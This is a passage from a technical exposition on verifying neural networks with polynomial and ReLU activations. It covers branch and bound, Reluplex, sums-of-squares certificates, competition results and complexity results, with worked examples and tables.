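The search in step 3 can get stuck in a local minimum, so it gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the proof depends on step 4.

### A lower bound from second derivatives

The Hessian of g is the matrix of its second derivatives. If none of its eigenvalues is negative anywhere in the box, g is convex, and a downhill search finds the true minimum. For other functions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues add a quadratic term that makes the sum convex. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of input i, the new function is

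g_α(x) = g(x) + α · Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

Inside the box, every added product is zero or negative, so g_α never exceeds g, and the minimum of g_α is a lower bound for g. The new term adds 2α to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, so g_α is convex if no eigenvalue of the original Hessian is below −2α.

The difference between g and g_α is greatest at the centre of the box, where it equals α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths. Halving every side cuts this difference to a quarter, whereas it usually only halves the error of interval arithmetic.

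For a network of degree 2, the Hessian is constant. At higher degrees it varies over the box, so the program uses interval arithmetic to bound each entry. It then builds one matrix that covers the worst case by averaging the lower and upper bounds and subtracting from each diagonal entry half the total width of the intervals in that row. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is no larger than that of any Hessian in the box, so half the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues is a safe α.

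For STL10, a collection of colour photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, this matrix would have about 764 million entries. The program estimates the eigenvalue without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by it. Each multiplication takes little computation because of the network's product structure. The program computes α once for the whole box and reuses it for all the pieces.

### One split by hand

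Take the running example at the input (3, 1) and let each input change by up to 0.9. The box is 2.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.9 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.9, and the property is y > 0. The Hessian of 4x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 4 and −4, so α = 2 and

g_α = 4x₁x₂ + 2(x₁ − 2.1)(x₁ − 3.9) + 2(x₂ − 0.1)(x₂ − 1.9).

Its minimum on the box is at (2.9, 0.1), where it equals 1.16 − 1.6 = −0.44. A downhill search on y itself ends at the corner (2.1, 0.1) with y = 0.84. The minimum of y is therefore somewhere between −0.44 and 0.84, which doesn't settle the property. We cut the box at x₁ = 3 and repeat the calculation on each half with the new limits:

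| Range of x₁ | True minimum of y | Bound from g_α | Bound from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 3.9 | 0.84 | −0.44 | −6.36 |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.84 | 0.595 | −2.76 |
| 3.0 to 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.955 | −2.4 |

One split completes the proof. Interval arithmetic again does not account for the cancellation, here between the hidden units 4x₁(1 + x₂) and 4x₁, so it would need many more pieces.

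With 784 inputs, splitting is much less effective. If the box's sides are all equal, halving one of them reduces the greatest difference between g and g_α by only about 0.1%, and halving all of them produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Most successful proofs on images probably finish within the first few boxes. They can finish this early only for small ε, because the greatest difference is αε² times the number of inputs.

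### What they could verify in 2022

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the first 1,000 images of each test set on a single GPU. The table shows their results for convolutional networks, with a limit of 120 seconds for each competing class. The program checks the time limit only between rounds, so some images took longer. All percentages are shares of the images tested. The column "No counterexample found" gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search found no counterexample. No sound verifier could prove a larger share.

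| Images | Degree | Accuracy | ε | Proved robust | No counterexample found | Proved by DeepT-Fast | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6% | 0.015 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 91.3% | 50 |
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6% | 0.026 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 59.7% | 69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5% | 1/255 | 44.4% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 136 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5% | 2/255 | 25.4% | 27.5% | 1.4% | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 1/255 | 45.5% | 46.7% | 19.5% | 275 |
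| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6% | 2/255 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 0.5% | 224 |
| STL10 (360 images) | 4 | 38.1% | 1/255 | 21.7% | 21.9% | 14.7% | 2,481 |

DeepT-Fast, a method developed for transformers, tracks some of the dependence between neurons and took at most 26 seconds per image. Branch and bound with plain interval bounds proved no images robust in any of these tests.

The radii are small, since a change of 1/255 is one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file. Doubling the radius from 1/255 to 2/255 on the degree-4 CIFAR-10 network raised the share of undecided images from 1.2% to 14%, as expected when the error of the bound grows at least fourfold.

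Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, can also verify degree-2 networks exactly, because it can find the global minimum of any quadratic function on a box. Of the 460 images that a CIFAR-10 network with 16 hidden units classified correctly, both methods proved 277 robust at radius 1/255 and found counterexamples for the other 183. Gurobi took 250 seconds on average, and branch and bound took one second. At radius 4/255, Gurobi settled every image, but branch and bound ran out of time on five. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL10 because it needs the whole matrix of quadratic coefficients.

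The method failed on networks of high degree. On two MNIST networks of degree 8, the program proved only 0.0% and 0.6% of the images robust, although the search found no counterexample for 80.2% and 91.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer while the program bounds the Hessian. A verifier for ReLU networks had proved 62.0% and 73.5% of the images robust on networks with about the same number of weights.

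More inputs also made verification harder. Three networks of degree 4, trained on STL10 images at different sizes, were tested at radius 1/255. At 96 × 96 pixels, the program proved 4.8% of images robust out of a possible 10.6%. At 32 × 32, it proved 17.9% out of a possible 18.0%, but accuracy was lower, at 31.8% instead of 35.1%.

### When the minimum is exactly zero

The method is complete in the sense that its lower and upper bounds converge to the true minimum of g as splitting continues. If that minimum is positive, every remaining box eventually gets a positive lower bound. If it is negative, the boxes around the minimum eventually become so small that any point in them is a counterexample. Neither argument works when the minimum is exactly zero.

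A network with one input that computes y = (x² − 2)² for x between 1 and 2 has a minimum of 0 at x = √2. So y ≥ 0 is true and y > 0 is false, but branch and bound can fail to settle either claim. If its lower bounds are even slightly too low, it can't prove y ≥ 0, because the bound for the box containing √2 always stays below zero. It also can't find a counterexample to y > 0, because the only one is √2, which is irrational, and the program tests only rational numbers.

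Both claims can be decided algebraically. The critical points satisfy 4x(x² − 2) = 0, and eliminating x gives y(y − 4) = 0. Sturm's method shows that x² − 2 has a root between 1 and 2, so the value y = 0 occurs.

The published algorithm stops when the two bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, then reports the property as proved if the upper bound is positive. That answer would be wrong for y > 0 in this example, so the program is sound only up to a tolerance. The lower bounds also come from a numerical search, which gives too high a value if stopped early. An easy fix for this second problem is to use the minimum of a tangent plane over the box, which is a safe lower bound wherever the search stops because a convex function lies above each of its tangent planes.

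A trained classifier will almost never have a minimum of exactly zero at a radius chosen in advance. But when two networks are equivalent, their difference is zero everywhere, so a lower bound with any slack fails on every box. The normal form can still prove equivalence if the networks are small enough to expand.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Most leading verifiers now split the ranges of individual neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from ReLU to other activations and to operations with several inputs, such as multiplication. Its method, GenBaB, encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these into a linear bound on the output.

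For a squaring unit t² with t between l and u, the upper line joins the two endpoints of the curve, and any tangent can serve as the lower line. We can try this on the original form of the running example, y = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)², using the same box as before. The best lower bound of this kind is −2.4. The second unit's input, x₁ − x₂, ranges from 0.2 to 3.8. If we split that range at 2, each part has a tighter upper line, and suitable tangents for the first unit give

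y ≥ 2.2x₁ + 6.6x₂ − 4.44 ≥ 0.84 if x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2
y ≥ 11.6x₂ − 0.81 ≥ 0.35 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.

This proves y > 0 by splitting a neuron once. In an image classifier, a neuron's range depends on many pixels, so splitting it can achieve more than splitting one pixel.

The midpoint is the best place to split a squaring unit, but this isn't true of every function. Shi and colleagues calculate good splitting points in advance by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines, and store them in a table. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

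The tests also covered sigmoid, tanh and GeLU activations, and LSTMs and vision transformers, which multiply neurons. GenBaB should in principle handle the product-based networks too. A degree-2 network with 16 hidden units has only 32 linear expressions to split, compared with 784 or more inputs. A published comparison on such networks is hard to find, so it is unclear how far the 2022 figures could be improved.

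### Current verifiers and the competition

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample. It cut the running time on Lyapunov networks by more than half.

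In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combined linear bounds, branch and bound, and GPUs.

None of the 2026 benchmarks is described as a network with polynomial activations, though two come close. One uses a ReLU network to predict settings for electrical power grids, then checks the physical constraints with quadratic, sigmoid and trigonometric functions. The other, from Collins Aerospace, includes a squaring operation among leaky ReLUs and max pooling, and has 1.2 million inputs. A benchmark on Lyapunov stability replaces the equations of a flying drone with a small ReLU network so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity.

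When a minimum is close to zero, rounding can decide whether a counterexample counts. Under the competition's 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for reporting the property as proved. Tools don't yet have to supply a proof when they report that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

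## ReLU networks written as polynomial constraints

ReLU is not a polynomial, but polynomial constraints can describe it exactly. If a neuron receives the number u, its output h equals max(0, u) exactly when

h(h − u) = 0, h ≥ 0, h − u ≥ 0.

The equation h(h − u) = 0 makes h either 0 or u, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. If we verify a ReLU network like a polynomial one, with one equation per neuron and a Gröbner basis, we lose this selection, because a Gröbner basis computation uses only the equations. The graph of ReLU consists of two half-lines that meet at the origin, whereas the equation describes the full lines h = 0 and h = u, including the half of each that is not on the graph.

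### An output that the network cannot produce

Take the running example, replace the squares with ReLUs, and add the hidden units instead of subtracting them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

The output is never negative, so in particular it is never −2. To prove this with a Gröbner basis, we would look for 1 in the ideal of

h₁(h₁ − x₁ − x₂) = 0
h₂(h₂ − x₁ + x₂) = 0
y − h₁ − h₂ = 0
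y + 2 = 0.

At the input (−1, 0), both hidden units receive −1 and the network outputs 0. But the equations allow each hidden unit to equal −1, which gives y = −2. The system has a solution, so 1 is not in the ideal and the proof fails.

Counting only real roots could remove the misleading solutions for polynomial networks because those solutions were not real. This solution is real, so Sturm's and Hermite's methods would count it, and only the inequalities exclude it.

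Eliminating the hidden units from the first three equations gives

y(y − x₁ − x₂)(y − x₁ + x₂)(y − 2x₁) = 0,

with one factor for each way of choosing a line for each neuron. The network uses each factor in only one part of the plane:

| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | both | 2x₁ |
| + | − | first | x₁ + x₂ |
| − | + | second | x₁ − x₂ |
| − | − | neither | 0 |

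These four parts are activation regions. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) defines an activation region as the set of all inputs that make the same neurons active. Finitely many linear inequalities describe each region, and the network is linear on it.

### How many pieces there are

Each neuron's equation is satisfied on two lines, so k neurons give 2ᵏ combinations of lines. The equations already form a Gröbner basis if later layers rank above earlier ones, because the leading term of each hidden unit's equation is the square of its own variable. For any input, they have exactly 2ᵏ solutions, counted with multiplicity. A network with 300 neurons therefore has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ solutions, only one of which gives the network's actual values.

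One of the wrong solutions sets every unit in the last hidden layer to 0, which the equations permit for any input. The output then equals the output layer's bias, so no Gröbner basis of these equations can prove that the output differs from that bias.

Many of the 2ᵏ combinations correspond to no region. With two inputs and one layer of ten neurons, there are 1,024 combinations, but the lines where neurons switch on or off divide the plane into at most 56 regions. Deeper networks can have many more regions, and Alexandr and Montúfar note that the number can be exponential in the number of weights. They also cite work showing that, for natural choices of random weights, the expected number is often much smaller than the maximum.

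The missing regions also spoil the test for equations, which was complete for polynomial networks. Consider a network with one input x and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which is the absolute value of x. The equation y² = x² holds for every input, but y² − x² is not in the ideal, because the equations also allow both hidden units to be 0 when x is not. The ideal contains only the weaker equation y³ = x²y.

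### Using squares to enforce the signs

Slack variables turn the two inequalities into equations. Write h = s² and h − u = t². Then h(h − u) = 0 becomes s²t² = 0, and we can describe the neuron by

h = s², u = s² − t², st = 0.

This is exact over the real numbers. If t = 0, then h = u = s², the active half-line. If s = 0, then h = 0 and u = −t², the inactive half-line.

Over the complex numbers, s² and t² can take any value, so the constraints again allow both full lines. Eliminating s and t gives back h(h − u) = 0, so the new variables don't help a Gröbner basis computation. They also increase the number of solutions for a given nonzero u from two to four. A layer of ten neurons then has 4¹⁰, or about a million, solutions for a typical input. Of these, 1,024 are real, and they all describe the same run of the network because they differ only in the signs of s and t.

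What the new variables do provide is a way to use sums of squares. In the two-neuron example, y = s₁² + s₂². Adding y + 2 = 0 to the system puts

2 + s₁² + s₂²

in the ideal, and no real solution can make this zero. After dividing by 2, it is a certificate of the kind described by the real Nullstellensatz. It restates the obvious argument that two nonnegative numbers cannot add up to −2.

### Straight pieces and corners

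Once we know which neurons in a ReLU network are active, its constraints are linear equations and inequalities, so we can check a linear property efficiently with linear programming and don't need a Gröbner basis.

In an appendix on ReLU networks, Alexandr and colleagues point out that the decision boundary is flat within each activation region, so its ED degree there is 1 and distances to it are simple to compute. The difficulty comes from the number of regions and how their boundary pieces fit together.

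For example, suppose the two-neuron network assigns an input to one class if y > 1 and to the other if y < 1. The boundary y = 1 has three straight pieces. For the test input (1.5, 1), where y = 3, the table compares the lines containing these pieces.

| Line | Nearest point on the full line | Distance | Why the point is not on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1/2 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | the second neuron is inactive there |
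| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.061 | the second neuron is active there |
| x₁ − x₂ = 1 | (1.75, 0.75) | 0.354 | the first neuron is active there |

The true nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), the corner where the first two pieces meet, at distance 1.118. A verifier that used only the equations would report a robustness radius of 0.354, which is safe but less than a third of the true value. A verifier that discarded the three false points and did not check the corners would find no boundary. Minimising the distance over each region, with its inequalities included, avoids both mistakes. Each of these problems is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

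For polynomial boundaries, the number of real candidates changes when two critical points merge. Alexandr and colleagues explain that critical points cannot merge on a flat piece. As the test input changes, the nearest point instead jumps from one piece to another or moves onto a corner.

### Reluplex

The obvious complete method solves one linear program for each activation pattern. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these programs. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable so that all the linear equations hold. It then looks for a value outside its permitted range and corrects it, changing other values as needed to preserve the equations.

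Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its input u and output h, and lets them temporarily violate h = ReLU(u). Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the absolute-value network above, asking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. Start with every variable at 0. The output is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the hidden units, so raise h₁ to 0.5.
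3. Now h₁ is 0.5 but its neuron receives 0. Raise that neuron's input to 0.5, which means x = 0.5.
4. The second neuron then receives −0.5. Its output is still 0, which is correct, so the search ends with the solution x = 0.5.

The program never had to guess which neurons were active. It splits the problem into a case with u ≥ 0 and a case with u ≤ 0 only after correcting the same neuron several times (five in the experiments).

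Bounds often make splitting unnecessary. The two-neuron network cannot output −2 because h₁ and h₂ are both at least 0, and Reluplex can derive this without any search. Proving that y ≤ 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1 takes more work:

- If the first neuron is inactive, y = h₂, which is at most 2.
- If both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

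The first case covers two activation patterns because the bound on h₂ holds in both. The reduction in cases is much greater in larger networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds determined whether each remaining neuron was active.

The Reluplex paper evaluates the solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs in 6 hidden layers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

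More realistic properties took longer. One was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, averaging about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. A property about distant, slower aircraft averaged 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Even these large searches needed far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

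Katz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete. However, their program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but they say that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Why splitting works so well for ReLU

A ReLU is exactly linear on each side of 0, so splitting it there removes the need for approximation. If a verifier splits all k neurons, each remaining case is a linear program, and the search ends after at most 2ᵏ cases. Splitting the range of a squaring unit leaves two shorter curves, whose linear bounds still have some error.

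This also removes the problem of a minimum that is exactly zero, which could keep branch and bound from finishing on polynomial networks. Linear programs with rational coefficients can be solved exactly in rational arithmetic. If a ReLU network with rational weights violates a linear property somewhere in a box with rational limits, it also violates it at a rational input, so √2 cannot be the only counterexample, as it was in the polynomial example.

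α,β-CROWN also splits ReLUs, but it discards cases with linear bounds instead of running simplex on each one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for convolutional networks that builds on Reluplex itself.

None of these methods makes the worst case easy. Katz and colleagues show that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and solving general polynomial constraints is thought to be harder still. Algebraic methods would be useful if they could handle many activation patterns at once.

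### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

One idea is to approximate each ReLU by a polynomial, verify the resulting polynomial network, and then use a bound on the approximation error to extend the proof to the original network. An interpolating polynomial has no error if the ReLU's input takes only a few integer values, but it always has some error on an interval around zero.

When u lies between −2 and 2, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU is

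p(u) = u²/4 + u/2 + 1/8,

which is never wrong by more than 1/8. Using it for both neurons in the example gives the polynomial network

ŷ = x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + 1/4.

When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, ŷ is at most 2.25. The two approximations together change the output by at most 1/4, so this proves that y ≤ 2.5, though the true maximum is 2.

In general, suppose the approximation changes the output by at most E. The maximum of the polynomial network then differs from that of the original network by at most E, and we have to add another E to turn a bound on the polynomial network into a bound on the original. The method is therefore sure to work only if the property has a margin of at least 2E. In the example above, the proof lost 0.5, the most it could have lost.

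A higher degree reduces the error, but slowly, because a polynomial is smooth and ReLU has a corner. Sergei Bernstein's 1914 results on approximating the absolute value imply that the best polynomial of degree d approximates ReLU between −R and R with an error of about 0.14R/d. We would need a degree of about 112 to be sure of proving y ≤ 2.01 in our two-neuron example.

Depth makes this much worse. Let δ be the error of the approximation at one neuron, and suppose the absolute values of the weights entering any neuron or output add up to at most M. Each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer by M and add δ. After s hidden layers, the output error is at most

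δ(M + M² + … + Mˢ).

With six hidden layers and M = 10, this is about 1.1 million times δ. Guaranteeing an output error below 0.1 would require a polynomial of degree about 1.6 million for each activation, even if every neuron's input stayed between −1 and 1. The degree of the whole network would be the sixth power of that. The actual error is probably far smaller than this bound, but a verifier would have to prove that it is.

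The proof must also show that no neuron in the polynomial network receives an input outside the chosen interval. Kern and colleagues showed how easily inputs leave the interval in encrypted networks. In their setting the polynomial network is the one in use, so a proof about it doesn't need to be transferred to a ReLU network.

### Sums of squares for ReLU networks

The Positivstellensatz can use the exact description of ReLU, including its inequalities. Newton and Papachristodoulou take this approach, and their method for splitting one large matrix condition into smaller ones appeared earlier. The search combines the constraints with unknown multipliers, which can be constants or polynomials. Higher-degree multipliers give tighter bounds but make the search larger.

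The two-neuron example shows how this works. Let a = 2h₁ − x₁ − x₂ and b = 2h₂ − x₁ + x₂. The neuron equations imply

a² = (x₁ + x₂)² and b² = (x₁ − x₂)²,

so a² + b² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4 on the square. Hence a + b is at most 2√2. Since y = x₁ + (a + b)/2, we get y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414. This argument needs only constant multipliers, and no proof with constant multipliers alone can do better.

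Multiplying constraints together gives the exact bound. Write

g₁ = h₁ − x₁ − x₂ and g₂ = h₂ − x₁ + x₂,

which are both at least 0 by the ReLU inequalities. Wherever the neuron equations hold,

(1 − x₁)(2 − y) = (1 − x₁ − g₁)² + (1 − x₁ − g₂)² + (1 + x₂)g₁ + (1 − x₂)g₂.

Every term on the right is nonnegative on the square, so y ≤ 2 whenever x₁ < 1, and by continuity also when x₁ = 1.

| Method | Bound on y |
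|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 |
| Linear bounds without splitting | 3 |
| Quadratic approximation of ReLU | 2.5 |
| Squares with constant multipliers | 2.414 |
| Squares with products of constraints | 2 |
| Splitting the neurons | 2 |

The last identity covers all four activation patterns without splitting any neuron, which was our reason for using algebra. For larger networks, such proofs can't always be short unless NP equals co-NP.

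Newton and Papachristodoulou keep the search manageable by grouping variables by layer. Each ReLU constraint involves only one neuron and the layer before it, so a network with ℓ hidden layers gives ℓ + 1 overlapping groups of variables. A network with two inputs and five hidden layers of eight neurons has 42 variables, and a search using all their monomials of degree up to 2 would need a matrix with 946 rows. A group of two neighbouring eight-neuron layers needs only 153. Adding layers therefore increases the computation much less than widening them. Interval arithmetic also helps, because if it shows that a neuron is always active or always inactive, a linear equation can replace one of that neuron's inequalities.

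In the 2023 journal version of their paper, they compared the method with α,β-CROWN and DeepPoly, a fast method based on linear bounds. The networks had random weights, two inputs and two outputs. The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Hidden layers | Activation | Squares, degree-2 multipliers | Squares, lowest-degree multipliers | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 8 | ReLU | 688 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
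| 5 layers of 25 | sigmoid | too expensive | 71.0 | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| 12 layers of 5 | tanh | 462 | 2.0 | 208 | 0.2 |

On the ReLU network, degree-2 multipliers gave nearly optimal bounds, tighter than those of the other methods. Constant multipliers gave bounds only as good as those of DeepSDP, an earlier method that took 3.9 seconds.

The quality of these bounds is encouraging, but the method may not scale to larger networks, since the accurate search took more than 11 minutes on a ReLU network with only 40 neurons. α,β-CROWN might also have reached the same bounds with more time. It can be complete for ReLU networks if it keeps splitting neurons, and it ran for less than 1% as long as the accurate search.

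### Equations for a whole architecture

Alexandr and Montúfar also apply algebra to ReLU networks, but they fix a set of inputs and the neurons active on each, and let the weights vary. The outputs are then polynomials in the weights, and eliminating the weights leaves equations that the outputs must satisfy.

One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases. Suppose that only the first hidden unit is active on two given inputs. Both output vectors must then be multiples of the same vector, namely the weights leaving that unit. If the network outputs (p, q) on one input and (r, s) on the other, it follows that

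ps − qr = 0.

For instance, no choice of weights with this activation pattern can give (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on the other.

Computing such equations with Gröbner bases quickly becomes impractical, so Alexandr and Montúfar derive them from the ranks of matrices. If all the inputs share an activation pattern, there are no biases, and the narrowest layer has r active units, then every square submatrix with r + 1 rows of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs has determinant 0. Alexandr and Montúfar describe all the equations in this case, and some of them when the inputs have different patterns.

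They suggest that these equations could help verification by adding constraints beyond the usual boxes and convex sets. The benefit is unclear for a single trained network, because the verifier already has the weights. The weights determine the exact linear function on each region, which is stronger information than equations for a whole architecture. The equations also concern outputs on a fixed list of inputs, whereas a verifier has to cover every input in a set. They could be more useful to someone who can see a network's outputs but not its weights, because outputs that break the equations rule out the assumed architecture or activation pattern.

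### Polynomial splines

Alexandr and colleagues suggest polynomial splines, which are activations made of several polynomial pieces, as an intermediate case for future study. They expect these to combine the difficulties of ReLU and polynomial networks.

The square of ReLU is a simple example. It is 0 for negative inputs and u² for positive ones. Suppose a network with two such units decides between two classes by the sign of

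1 − ReLU(x₁)² − ReLU(x₂)².

When both inputs are positive, the decision boundary is a quarter of the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. When x₂ is negative, it is the half-line x₁ = 1, and when x₁ is negative, it is the half-line x₂ = 1. A complete verifier would have to split the neurons to find these pieces, as it would for ReLU, then solve a polynomial system on the curved piece and check which solutions are real and lie in the right region.

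## How the cost grows and what exact arithmetic leaves out

Polynomial networks and ReLU networks are hard to verify for different reasons. Complexity theorists compare them by how the work grows on the worst instances, and the comparison depends heavily on what it takes to show that a property is false.

### ReLU networks and short proofs

A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and Katz and colleagues placed ReLU verification in NP by using the counterexample itself as the proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, and the original proof doesn't show that there is always one short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead list the linear piece that each neuron is on, as in the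 earlier proof that two ReLU networks differ. Finding a counterexample is then a linear program, and a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution also has a short one.

They also corrected the argument that the problem is NP-hard, which encodes a logical formula in a network. It remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by trying every activation pattern.

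### Why polynomial activations are harder

Wurm (2023) asked the same question for other activations in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, with linear inequalities describing the inputs and outputs. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, but ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that we can translate in polynomial time into asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution.

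Verifying a polynomial network clearly belongs to this class. To see why it is as hard as anything in the class, we need to encode an arbitrary polynomial system in a network. Squaring units can do this because

xw = ((x + w)² − (x − w)²)/4
w = ((w + 1)² − (w − 1)²)/4.

Take the equation x³ = 2. We add an input w to stand for x² and build a network with the two outputs x² − w and xw. The network can output (0, 2) exactly when 2 has a real cube root. Larger systems break up into products in the same way, so one hidden layer is enough. With two squaring layers we need only one output:

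y = (x² − w)² + (xw − 2)².

This is 0 only when x is the cube root of 2 and w is its square, so the only counterexample to "y is never 0" is irrational. We can still describe it exactly by its equations and an interval around each number. For larger systems, though, no known description is always short and easy to check, so the NP argument fails.

Schaefer and colleagues report that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, though most researchers consider it unlikely. Polynomial networks are therefore at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks in the worst case, and probably harder.

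### Sigmoid, tanh and an open problem

Polynomial networks have one theoretical advantage over networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) eventually settles every question about them, but no known method does this for sigmoid networks.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that an algorithm for verifying all networks built with any of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU exists exactly when Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. Alfred Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers. He asked whether one still exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s. A positive answer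 would mean that an algorithm exists for networks that use only sigmoid and tanh, but a negative answer might not rule one out, because the equivalence also involves the logarithmic activation.

Exact equality is the difficulty, because a computer can prove that a number is not 0 by calculating enough digits, but no quantity of zeros proves that it is 0. Schanuel's conjecture would help by limiting which algebraic relations can hold among numbers and their exponentials. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) states it for n complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rational numbers. Among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n satisfy no nontrivial polynomial relation with rational coefficients. Applied to 1 and πi, whose exponentials are e and −1, the conjecture implies that no such relation connects e and π, which has not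 been proved.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that if the conjecture holds, there is an algorithm for Tarski's problem. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, show that under the same assumption, a simple list of axioms determines every true statement in the problem. An algorithm could then list all proofs from these axioms until it found one for a given statement or its negation. D'Aquino and Eterović still assume the conjecture in their November 2026 paper.

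The complexity is different when a small error is allowed. Isac and colleagues note that finding a network's largest output to within a given tolerance is NP-complete if the activations have bounded slope, as sigmoid and tanh do. The slope of t² is unbounded, so this result does not cover squaring units.

### Narrow networks and repeated networks

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verifying ReLU networks remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. Their networks simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. Two of the four numbers passed between layers store the machine's tape as base-4 digits, using only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function such as a ReLU network extract the leading digit. Most points in a box do not encode a valid tape. To keep such points from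 counting as counterexamples, a third number flags any input on which the machine reads an invalid digit.

The same networks become much harder to verify when a system applies them repeatedly, as a controller does. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps. If the problem's size grows in proportion to that limit, verification is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, so that 30 digits can stand for a billion steps, verification is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. With no limit, it is undecidable. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates avoid following the steps, but a search for one can fail even when the property is true.

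Bournez and colleagues also extend their results to most other common activations, including sigmoid and tanh. Verification is NP-complete for these activations with six neurons per layer and a tolerance for small errors. The theorem excludes polynomials. In a polynomial network, the degree grows with depth even when the layers are narrow.

The table compares how hard it is to find a counterexample in the main cases.

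| Problem | Worst case | Polynomial time if we limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equation on all inputs, polynomial network | polynomial time with a randomised test | nothing further |
| Binarized network | NP-complete | the number of inputs |
| ReLU network, linear property | NP-complete | the number of ReLUs |
| Polynomial network, linear property | ∃ℝ-complete | the number of inputs and the total degree |
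| Network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and logarithmic ReLU | decidable exactly if Tarski's question has a positive answer | not known |
| ReLU network applied any number of times | undecidable | the number of steps and of ReLUs |

### The worst case for Gröbner bases

Computing a Gröbner basis can take far more work than the problem requires. Ernst Mayr and Albert Meyer showed in 1982 that the work can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Their examples use only low-degree polynomials, but each new group of variables squares an exponent, which grows from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and has 309 digits after ten groups.

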